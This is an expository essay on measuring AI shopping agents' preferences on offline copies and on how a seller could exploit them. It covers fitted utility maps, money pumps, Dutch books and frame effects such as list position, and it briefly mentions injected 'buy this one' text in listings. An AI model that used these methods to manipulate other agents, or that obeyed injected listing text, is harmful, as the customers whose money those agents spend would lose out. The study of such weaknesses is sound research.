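# Prompt and framing sensitivity and the transfer of measured AI preferences to live transactions

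## How preferences are measured on copies of an AI agent and used in trades

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act for a person or firm, called its principal, by searching shops, comparing offers, negotiating and paying. Agents already spend real money. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for goods once the user has checked the seller, items and total and confirmed the payment. Some online retailers accept agents as customers and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

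Companies that train language models also sell access to them by the query, so anyone can often query the model that runs a stranger's shopping agent. Suppose a seller of fitness watches expects customers to send agents that run on a particular model. The seller can show that model thousands of made-up selections of watches and record which watch it picks, without making a sale. An instance used this way is an offline copy. A live transaction is a purchase that a customer's agent later makes with the customer's money. The seller can use the copy's answers to fit a preference map, a record of the agent's rankings, the prices it would pay or the odds it would accept. A seller who then tries to profit from that map, or from flaws in the agent's choices, is an exploiter.

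Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built roughly the apparatus such a seller would need. Their mock shop showed eight products in a grid. They instructed the model to act as a personal shopping assistant for someone with no stated requirements and to put one product in the cart. Across repeated trials with shuffled positions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A map of preferences therefore applies to one model, and even to one version of that model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the products' shares of the agent's purchases changed substantially.

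### What the agent reads, and who writes it

During a purchase the model works from its training and from one long text, its input, which several parties write.

| Part of the input | What it holds | Who writes it in a live purchase |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions about the agent's job and limits | The platform that runs the agent |
| User message | The request: "a good fitness watch, under $150" | The principal |
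| Retrieved text | Listings, search results, reviews, offers from the other side | The counterparty, its rivals and other outsiders |
| Earlier turns | Everything so far in the session | All of the above, and the agent itself |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its models' behavior, ranks these parts by authority. The developer of an application outranks its user, and text returned by a tool has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that the model should treat instructions inside search results as information and need not obey the AI agent on the other side of a negotiation. If models follow these rules, the watch seller gains nothing by writing "buy this one" into a listing. But the model still has to read and weigh the listing to make its choice.

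When testing an offline copy, the seller writes all four parts of the input. OpenAI lets developers submit any sequence of messages, including replies attributed to the model that it never produced, so the seller can make up an entire shopping session, including its history. In a live transaction, the seller writes only one of several listings. The seller normally can't see the platform's system prompt, and even the user may not know what it contains. The seller therefore has to guess most of the context of the choice, which is everything in the input besides the options.

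### Building the map

The standard method is the forced choice. The tester describes two options, labels them A and B, and tells the model to answer with one letter. A model may lean towards whichever option comes first, so the tester also asks with the options swapped and averages the two results, which is called counterbalancing. The tester repeats each version because a model's answer to the same input can vary. Suppose a copy picks a certain watch in 9 of 10 queries when it comes first and in 5 of 10 when it comes second. The tester records 14 out of 20, or 70%, in the map.

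Recent studies add further controls. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, present every pair of options to the model in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels in place of A and B. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) requires the model to carry out the task it picked. "Prefers" here means that a model chooses one option more often, as if from a ranking, so none of this requires a view about whether the model wants anything.

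A table of percentages becomes a map when the tester fits a utility model to it. The usual one goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) recounts. It gives each option x a utility that varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ(x), following a bell curve with variance σ²(x). The model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

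P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Equal means give 50%, and the percentage climbs towards 100 as the gap between the means grows.

With only three watches, the utilities can be fitted by hand. There are too few pairs to estimate the variances as well, so we set every σ to 1, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does for a list of 500 items. The square root is then √2, about 1.414. If the copy picks A over B 70% of the time, Φ(z) = 0.70 gives z = 0.524, and the utility gap is 0.524 × 1.414 = 0.74. The gaps for the other two pairs are calculated the same way.

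| Pair | Observed choices | Implied gap | Prediction of the fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.74 | 71% |
| B over C | 60% | 0.36 | 61% |
| A over C | 80% | 1.19 | 79% |

The gaps are slightly inconsistent, since 0.74 + 0.36 is 1.10 but the direct comparison of A with C gives 1.19. A least-squares fit with the average utility set at zero gives each watch a utility equal to the sum of its gaps over the other two, divided by three. This is (0.74 + 1.19)/3 = 0.64 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.52 for C. Putting these utilities back into the formula gives the last column. Software fits the utilities by maximum likelihood, meaning that it searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable, and here it would give nearly the same numbers.

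To measure the effect of price, the seller treats watch A at each of several prices as a separate option and fits a utility to each. If every extra $10 lowers A's utility by 0.4, then A's lead of 0.77 over B is worth about $19, and the seller can raise the price by that much before the agent picks A only half the time. This works even on a rational agent, because the seller has learned what the buyer would pay, which buyers ordinarily keep to themselves.

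### The main precedent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave the method its present form in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Of these models, 18 were open and 5 proprietary, and all dated from 2024 or earlier. They generally asked each question ten times, in both orders, at temperature 1 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would have been expensive. They began with a random selection, fitted the Thurstonian model, and then concentrated on pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons.

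Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest ones, the chance that three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but a trader who relied on fitted utilities to predict such answers would still be wrong fairly often.

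They then checked whether superficial changes disturbed the map. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitals, spacing and spelling, reworded the question, renamed the options, and buried the question in long software-engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Changing the temperature left correlations above 0.99, and the number of repetitions mattered more. (They took a model's habit of always answering "A" for a sign of indifference, a reading open to dispute.)

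These checks are reassuring about the broad ranking but much less so about trades. A ranking of items as different as kayaks and asteroids will correlate from one measurement to the next even if the model swaps many items ranked close together, and a seller deals in close items, such as two similar watches at similar prices. The checks also did not vary whom the model was acting for. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to be a particular politician, its utilities changed a great deal. Those of a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

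Later studies disagree about how consistent the choices are. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten Llama models and found only 11 clear violations of transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Chawla and colleagues, with seven open-weight models, concluded that no single ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. Part of the disagreement arises because Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test. If x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, their test requires x to beat z at least 70% of the time, and a model can fail it without its preferences forming a cycle. Their models are also fairly small, and the trend Mazeika and colleagues found would predict less consistent choices from smaller models.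 But they also found outright cycles. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

An exploiter can use cyclic preferences to run a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting position with less money. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a candidate for a university post who holds contract A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and a $20 bribe, then B for C and another $20, then A for B and another $20. The candidate accepts each offer and ends up back with contract A, $60 poorer.

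A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence would stop after the first swap and keep C. Gustafsson answers with a version in which the dean asks for money at the outset. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses B, the dean offers a choice between C and A. The candidate foresees that they would choose C at the last step, and would therefore take B at the step before. This makes the opening choice one between B and paying a little for A, so the candidate pays.

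Philosophers need that refinement because they want to show that the preferences are irrational, and losing to someone who knows more doesn't show that. An exploiter doesn't need to prove irrationality. An agent that handles each offer in a fresh session, with no memory of the last, cannot look ahead anyway, so the crude pump may work on it. The exploiter does have to look for cycles in the raw table of choices, because fitted utilities are numbers on a line and can never form a cycle.

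A Dutch book, the betting equivalent of a money pump, is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated odds but together lose money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for the simplest case, in which the agent's probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 1. If an agent puts rain at 55% and no rain at 50%, and buys tickets that pay $1 at those prices, an exploiter can sell it one of each for $1.05 and pay out exactly $1 whether or not it rains.

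*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's actual forecasts of a stock's next-day return. The model put the probability of a moderate fall at 40.00%, a moderate rise at 38.33%, and one or the other at 81.67%. At those prices, an exploiter could buy the two separate $1 tickets for 78.33 cents and sell the combined ticket for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, leaving a profit of 3.34 cents. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% to about 20% of the total stake. Nobody could trade against these forecasts, so the figures measure inconsistency rather than earnings.

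### Why copies make this cheap

Learning this much about a human buyer would take months and require the buyer's patience. People remember earlier questions, get tired, change their minds and wonder why someone is asking. A copy of a model starts every session from the same state. Song and colleagues ran each trial separately so that no choice could influence the next, and Andrews and Sarkar put 365,100 queries to their models. The exploiter can run queries in parallel and drop any line of questioning that yields nothing useful, and the live agent has no record of it. If the provider reveals the probability of each possible answer, the exploiter does not need to repeat questions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses those probabilities to map preferences among 500 items with 12,500 comparisons, a tenth of all the pairs.

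Testers usually check a preference map by hiding the answers to some pairs of options and using the map to predict them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires 85% accuracy on these hidden pairs, and all 28 of its maps pass. But the hidden pairs come from the same kind of questioning as the rest, so passing is little evidence that a map predicts a model's choices in a shop. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits a separate map for each setting where a model might work, to see whether the maps agree.

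*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) stipulates that a player who pays to simulate an opponent learns what that opponent will do in the actual game. The watch seller has to assume that the live agent will choose as its copy did, even though the live agent is reading a system prompt the seller has never seen and a request from a customer the seller has never met.

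## Framing effects, random variation and relevant context

Suppose the seller's copy picked watch A in most test queries, but a customer's live agent then buys watch B. This can happen in three ways. First, the copy may itself pick B three times in ten, and the live purchase may be one of those times. This variation between answers to exactly the same input is sampling noise. Second, the shop may have listed B first, and the model may favour whatever comes first. The listing order is a frame, a way of presenting a choice that doesn't change what the principal would get from each option, and the lasting shift it causes in the answer is a frame effect. Third, the customer may have asked for a watch to swim with, when only B is waterproof. The context then gave the agent a good reason to pick B.

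A single purchase looks the same whether it resulted from a framing effect, random variation or relevant context. The seller can measure random variation and the effect of listing order by repeating and counterbalancing tests on the copy, but can't learn from those tests that a particular customer swims.

### Choices that depend on descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same programs described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first program, while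 the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. The difference between the groups was 50 percentage points, whereas chance alone typically produces a difference of about 5 points with groups of this size.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that a rational preference should not reverse with the frame, just as the taller of two mountains should not become the shorter one when the viewer moves. Psychologists call this requirement description invariance. Another of their problems shows that violating it can lead people to choose a worse option. Students made two decisions side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only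 3% did the opposite. Yet the popular pair combines to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The unpopular pair is $10 better in either outcome, and all 86 students who saw the pairs in combined form chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman used "frame" to mean the decision-maker's own conception of a problem, which the wording only partly controls. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, use it to mean something a tester can observe and vary. Their frame is information, such as the order of a list or a website's default option, that should not matter to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. In ordinary economic theory, a choice function takes a set of options A and returns one of them. Salant and Rubinstein add the frame f as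 a second input, so c(A, f) is the choice from A in frame f.

One of their examples is a buyer who multiplies each product's value by the number of advertisements for it and chooses the product with the highest result. Suppose watch A has a value of 10 and watch B a value of 8. With equal advertising, the buyer chooses A. If B has twice as many advertisements, its score is 16 to A's 10, and the buyer chooses B. An observer who records only purchases learns nothing about this buyer's values, since enough advertising can make the buyer choose any watch. An observer who also counts the advertisements can find that B overtakes A at 1.25 times as many advertisements, which is the ratio of A's value to B's. A seller can do the same with an offline copy of the buyer, but may see only the purchase in a live transaction.

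### Keeping only what holds in every frame

When choices conflict between frames, one option is to rely only on the comparisons that come out the same in every frame. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose this as a way to judge people's welfare. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame (their term is "ancillary condition"). Suppose a shopper always picks watch A over watch C, but their choice between A and B depends on which comes first. The rule ranks A above C and leaves A and B unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such a ranking never contains a cycle, so a planner who follows it can't be exploited by a money pump.

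That proof requires the person's choices from every finite set of options, but most preference maps rest on pairs alone. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when all three are available. The choices from pairs form a cycle. The choice from all three breaks it, because the person has now chosen A when C was available and C when A was available, so the rule ranks neither above the other. A tester who asked only about pairs would still have the cycle.

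The word "never" is also a problem for language models, which will give almost any answer if sampled often enough. A tester could weaken it to "less than half the time in every frame", but that makes cycles possible again, since three options can each be chosen a third of the time. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* raises a different objection to both formal models, arguing that frames matter for welfare even though the individual doesn't control them at the moment of choice.

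Bernheim and Rangel also offer a test for what counts as a frame. They ask whether a condition would stay the same if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, so it is a feature of the car, but the conditions under which the person happened to choose would not, so they are part of the frame. The test suits AI agents well because they do decide on someone else's behalf. When an agent buys a watch, water resistance is a property of the watch the user receives, while the watch's position on the search page is part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will sometimes draw this line in different places.

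### Preferences made up on the spot

Both models treat the method of asking as one more feature of the frame. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) covers it with a separate principle, procedure invariance, which requires equivalent ways of eliciting preferences to produce the same ranking. People violate this principle too. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, one bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% then set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

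Slovic argues that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on another because a question about price draws their attention to the amounts of money at stake. These reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners. A follow-up study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals came from cyclic preferences, while 90% came from the change of question. An exploiter who sees an agent choose one product but put a higher price on another therefore can't assume that the agent has cyclic preferences that could be used as a money pump.

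Slovic concludes from results like these that people often construct a preference while answering, whereas economists had assumed that people report one they already have. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence favors the third umpire's view.

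### Value, frame effect and noise

A short equation separates the parts of an answer:

answer = U(x) + d(x, f) + e

U(x) is the stable value of option x, d(x, f) is the effect of frame f on it, and e is noise that averages to zero over repeated queries. The answer can be a stated price or, in a forced choice, the momentary utility that determines which option is chosen. In the Thurstonian model, the tester fits a mean μ for each option, and μ includes both U and any effect d of the test frames.

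Suppose a copy's stable value for a watch is $150. Listing the watch first adds $8, listing it second subtracts $8, and single answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of $20. The standard deviation of the average of n answers is then $20/√n, which is $2 for 100 queries and 20 cents for 10,000. If the seller always lists the watch first, the average settles at $158, because repetition averages out the random variation but not the order effect. The seller becomes very sure of a number that is $16 too high for a shop that lists the watch second. Counterbalancing the order would give $150, but the live agent will see the watch in one position or the other, so its answers will center on $158 or $142.

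When an agent chooses between two products, only the difference between their frame effects affects the choice. In the earlier example, watch A's lead over watch B was worth about $19. A frame that favors B by $10 narrows that lead, and one that favors B by $25 makes the agent pick B most of the time.

The equation alone does not determine U, because adding $5 to U(x) and subtracting $5 from d(x, f) in every frame leaves every predicted answer the same. Testers resolve this by requiring d to average zero over the frames they test, so a different selection of frames can give a different U. Relevant context, unlike framing, changes U itself. For example, the same watch is worth more to a swimmer than to someone who only runs.

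### A test with flights, apartments and hotels

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used almost this equation in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, but with one lasting discrepancy for each question in place of d(x, f). They gave six models a short description of what a user wants, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority". In one kind of question, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, they presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

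A model's estimates of what each option is worth to the user should be consistent with its direct comparison of the options. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for room X and $420 for room Y, and the hotels charge $200 and $290. Room X then leaves the user $100 ahead and room Y $130 ahead, so in a direct comparison, Y should be able to cost $30 more and still match X. If the model's answer is instead that Y would have to be $20 cheaper to match X, the direct comparison favors X even though the separate estimates favor Y.

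Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions 15 times each, always in a fresh session. They then fitted the single set of item values that best matched all the average answers, without assuming how the values depend on an item's features. To see whether the remaining gaps were more than noise, they simulated data in which the fitted values were exactly right and the answers varied as much as the real ones, and compared the gaps. They did this separately for nine combinations of product type and user description. The gaps were larger than expected from noise in all nine combinations for five models, and in four for Qwen.

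| Model | Flights | Apartments, per month | Hotels, per night | Reversals in 48 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 5 |
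| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 1 |

The dollar figures are the typical (root-mean-square) gaps between the average answers and the best-fitting values, with each gap as a share of the average listed price in brackets. A reversal is a comparison in which the two kinds of question favored different offers by more than noise could explain.

Qwen's results on flights show why noise needs separate treatment. Its gaps were as large as any model's, but it failed only one of its three flight tests, while Gemini failed all three with gaps less than half the size. Qwen's answers varied so much that 15 repetitions were not enough to distinguish a lasting discrepancy from chance, and more repetitions might well have shown one.

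The design of the test partly explains the large hotel figures. It used only three hotel rooms, rated from half a star to five stars and priced at $100, $550 or $1,000, so three values had to account for 23 average answers. For flights, 19 values had to account for 38. Large gaps also produced few reversals. Across all six models, 19 of 288 comparisons were reversed, 12 of them on flights and only one on hotels. A $100 discrepancy need not change the winner if one room is far better than the other, whereas $15 can be enough between two similar flights.

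They also checked whether a direct comparison between two offers matches the sum of smaller comparisons that lead from one to the other. These sums disagreed less and seldom reversed a choice, but the error grew when they split a change into smaller steps. For GPT-OSS, it rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, though they tested only four such paths. An agent led through many small swaps is therefore likely to end up with a different result than a single direct comparison would give.

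All of this tests procedure invariance. Ford and colleagues used one fixed wording for each kind of question, so the discrepancies they found are not effects of phrasing. They also didn't question any people, so the results don't show whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

### Events and their descriptions

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests how phrasing affects forecasts. Besides checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, it checks whether a model gives an event the same probability when the wording changes, a property philosophers call extensionality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". If the model traded at those odds, someone could buy a $1 ticket from it for 3 cents and sell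 it back for 10 cents, a Dutch book with a guaranteed profit of 7 cents. With the same change in wording, Gemma 4's estimate fell from 20% to 10%, so a wording that raises one model's estimate may lower another's.

The study covered three models and three kinds of consistency, with ten scenarios for each kind. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios produced a contradiction in almost every combination of model and test. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, where the model could see its previous answers, the contradiction rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

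These rates overstate the effect of wording. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.7, described no repeated queries, and counted a difference of any size as a contradiction. Asking the same question twice might also have produced 3% and then 10%. To show a framing effect, a tester would have to query each description many times and compare the averages, as Ford and colleagues did for their two kinds of question.

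### Labels, paraphrases and budgets

It is easy to tell whether a list position is a frame or a good reason for a choice, but much harder to tell for a "best-seller" label. Salant and Rubinstein warn that many real choices come with additional relevant information, which is not a frame. If a shop awards the label based on actual sales, it is evidence that other buyers found the watch acceptable, and an agent that knows little else about the watch is right to give it some weight. The label is very weak evidence if any seller can add it for free. An agent can also overreact to real evidence, in which case the justified part of the shift belongs in U and the excess in d. One way to estimate the excess is to show exact sales figures for every watch and then add the label. The label then adds no new information, so any effect it still has on the choice is a frame effect.

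A paraphrase can also change a question's meaning in a less obvious way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats asking whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots as equivalent to asking whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as likely. Qwen 2.5 put blocking at 70% and striking down at 60%. The study counts this as a contradiction, but it may reflect a careful reading of the two terms. Gemini (30% and 35%) and Gemma (60% and 70%) put striking down higher, which is inconsistent whether or not the questions are equivalent. Even the disease problem has a similar ambiguity, since "200 people will be saved" does not strictly rule out that more will be. A tester who wants to measure d has to check, before looking at the answers, that both wordings would have the same correct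 answer in all circumstances.

A system prompt saying that the principal can spend at most $150 is relevant context, not a frame. It rules out a $180 watch, and the agent should obey it. A seller who mapped the agent's preferences without that sentence will predict its choices badly, but the agent has not acted irrationally. The limit can also make consistent preferences look inconsistent in a test. Suppose the principal would value two watches at $180 and $220 if they had plenty of money. With a $150 limit, they can pay at most $150 for either, so pricing each watch separately gives the same figure, while a comparison may still favor one by $40. Ford and colleagues exclude binding budgets from their model for this reason. However, one of their three apartment descriptions mentions "a reasonable rental budget", and five of the six models fitted worst on that description. The budget is probably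 not the whole explanation, because four of those five also fitted worst on the flight description that stressed a short trip, which sets no budget.

But the limit can also act as a frame. If the figure of $150 leads the agent to choose a $145 watch when a $90 one would do equally well, whether that choice is appropriate depends on what the customer meant by the figure. A stated budget may indicate the quality the customer expects or only the most they will spend, and neither the agent nor the tester can tell which from the number alone. Other parts of a system prompt, such as the role it assigns to the model, raise the same difficulty.

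### Whether a stable value has to exist

The equation assumes that there is a U for frames to disturb. Two findings support this assumption. In tests by Ford and colleagues, one set of values came within about 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and the broad rankings that Mazeika and colleagues measured held up when the language and layout changed. Rubinstein and Salant, in a separate essay, treat preferences as mental attitudes that can exist apart from any actual choice, so a person's inconsistent choices don't prove that the person has no preferences. An agent's purchase can also be judged against what the customer wanted before the agent opened any pages. By that standard, a shift that gets the customer a worse watch is a mistake, whether or not the model has a U.

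Slovic's answer is that there may be no underlying values for a frame to disturb. A best-fitting U is weak evidence against him, because a least-squares fit always produces one. Salant and Rubinstein prove that if an observer can't see the frames and places no restrictions on them, some frame-dependent rule will fit any pattern of choices. The equation also fits any pattern if d can take any value for every product and frame. It can be tested only with an added restriction, such as that d is small or that a given label is worth about the same on every watch. Even a stable ranking may not be a ranking of values. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a buyer considers only the first few options that catch the eye and picks the best of them. A ranking fitted to these choices mixes what the buyer notices with what the buyer likes, and an observer who doesn't know how many options the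 buyer considered can't separate the two from the choices alone.

A model's consistency within one chat doesn't show that its first answer reflected an existing preference. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people whose valuations depend on an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand but are orderly once that number is fixed. A model that made up its first answer and then stuck to it would look just as orderly.

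Bernheim and Rangel do without U. They treat choices as a guide to welfare in their own right, not as evidence of something underlying them. An exploiter doesn't need U either if the live agent sees the same frame as the copy, since a preference constructed on the spot may be constructed the same way every time. The gamblers in Las Vegas, for example, overpriced the riskier bet quite predictably. U matters to the exploiter when the live frame is new. If there is a stable value and d is usually small, answers from the tested frames are a fair guide to the untested one. Without a stable value, the exploiter has a separate list of answers for each frame and no grounds for extending any of them to a system prompt that the copy never received.

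## Option order, wording and sampling settings

How well answers from tested frames carry over to a new frame depends on the size of the frame effects. These effects are easiest to measure when a tester keeps the task and the information the same and changes something else, such as the order of the options, the wording of the question or the settings that control a model's randomness. A live purchase may differ from a seller's tests in all of these, and the seller often can't see the differences.

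### Position on the page

Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of position in their mock shop. For each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the results page. In each version, they shuffled the eight products across a two-by-four grid and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Since position was unrelated to product quality, any extra purchases at a given position must have come from the position itself.

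They then fitted a conditional logit model to the purchases. It gives each product j a score V(j), which adds up the effects of its position, price and other features, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = e^V(j) / Σ e^V(k)

The sum covers all eight products. If the products differ only in position, the published estimates imply the shares below. Without a position effect, every share would be 12.5%.

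| Model | Top row, left to right | Bottom row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

All three models favor the top row, but their column preferences differ. A seller who targets the top left corner because it works best with GPT-4.1 would gain almost nothing from that position with Gemini.

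The agents in this experiment saw a screenshot of the page, so the layout might have misled them. Allouah and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a plain text list. Position still affected the agents' choices, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoring the first item and Gemini the third. Claude had favored the middle columns on the web page, so a position effect measured there may not carry over to a data feed.

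They also told the agents to ignore position, which did little to reduce the effect in either format. When they added an instruction to prioritize price, the agents responded by becoming much more sensitive to price, but they still favored some positions. A model update changed the favored position from the bottom row in the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the top row in the official release. In a later poster that includes GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, Allouah and colleagues again report that position effects differ from model to model.

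Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) showed models lists of five hotels and found that, on average, they recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed last than when it was listed first. Most of the models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first slot by about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents choosing between two products took the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products were otherwise similar. When the agents saw images, their choice depended almost entirely on position. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a stronger position bias in humans than in most of the language models it tested.

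### Indifference or unreliability

Order effects also led to a dispute about the maps that Mazeika and colleagues had fitted to answers averaged over both orders. Critics pointed out that for some pairs the order influenced the answer more than the options did. They concluded that the models' preferences were weak at best, and that the method partly measured a habit of favoring one position. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this habit expresses indifference, because a model that must answer with one letter can't say that two options are equally good and may always say "A" instead.

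Suppose a seller tests three copies on watches A and B, with ten queries in each order.

| Copy | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when B is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, picks at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Indifferent, takes the first option to break the tie | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Prefers A, but has a strong pull towards the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |

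The map records a utility gap of zero for all three copies, which is wrong for the third. Suppose its true gap is 0.74 in favor of A, as in the first example of a fitted map, and being listed first adds 4 to a watch's utility. The Thurstonian formula then gives A a 99.96% chance of being chosen when it is listed first, Φ(4.74/√2), and a 1.1% chance when it is listed second, Φ(−3.26/√2). The average is 50.5%, which gives a fitted utility gap of 0.02.

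Counterbalancing worked for the stated prices in the earlier example because position added $8 in one order and subtracted $8 in the other. It fails here because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Once position has pushed the probability close to 100% in one order and close to 0% in the other, a real preference barely changes the average.

The seller can tell the second copy from the third by changing the price. If a copy uses order only to break ties, a small discount on B should make it choose B in both orders. The third copy would need a much larger discount. If every extra $10 lowers a watch's utility by 0.4, as before, the third copy keeps choosing A when it is listed first until A's price has risen by about $118. When A is listed second, the copy chooses it only after a price cut of about $82. The midpoint between those switching points is a rise of about $18, which is what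 A's lead of 0.74 is worth. The seller can therefore recover the preference by varying the price, but not from the averages in the table.

Experiments with prices support each side in different cases. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o picked the more expensive of two identical pairs of headphones only 1% of the time when the prices differed by 10%. A modest saving outweighed any preference GPT-4o had for the first position, as the indifference reading predicts. But when Allouah and colleagues offered identical products and made one of them 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one more than 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63% of the time. In their full shop, a place in the top row outweighed roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, so position was doing far more than breaking ties.

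Defenders of the maps can also argue that order could be one cause of the variation in utility that the Thurstonian model already allows from one choice to the next. They can add that this variation shrinks as models grow. This defends the ranking fairly well, because in the example above the average still rises whenever A's true lead rises, so with enough queries A still comes out ahead of B. But the model treats the variation as random, while anyone who can see the list can predict the effect of order. Order also makes the measured distances between options less accurate, and a seller needs those distances to set a price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found no sign that position distorted its price measurements, but cautions that a figure averaged over both orders only summarizes them and does not measure the strength of a preference free of position.

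### Two wordings of the same question

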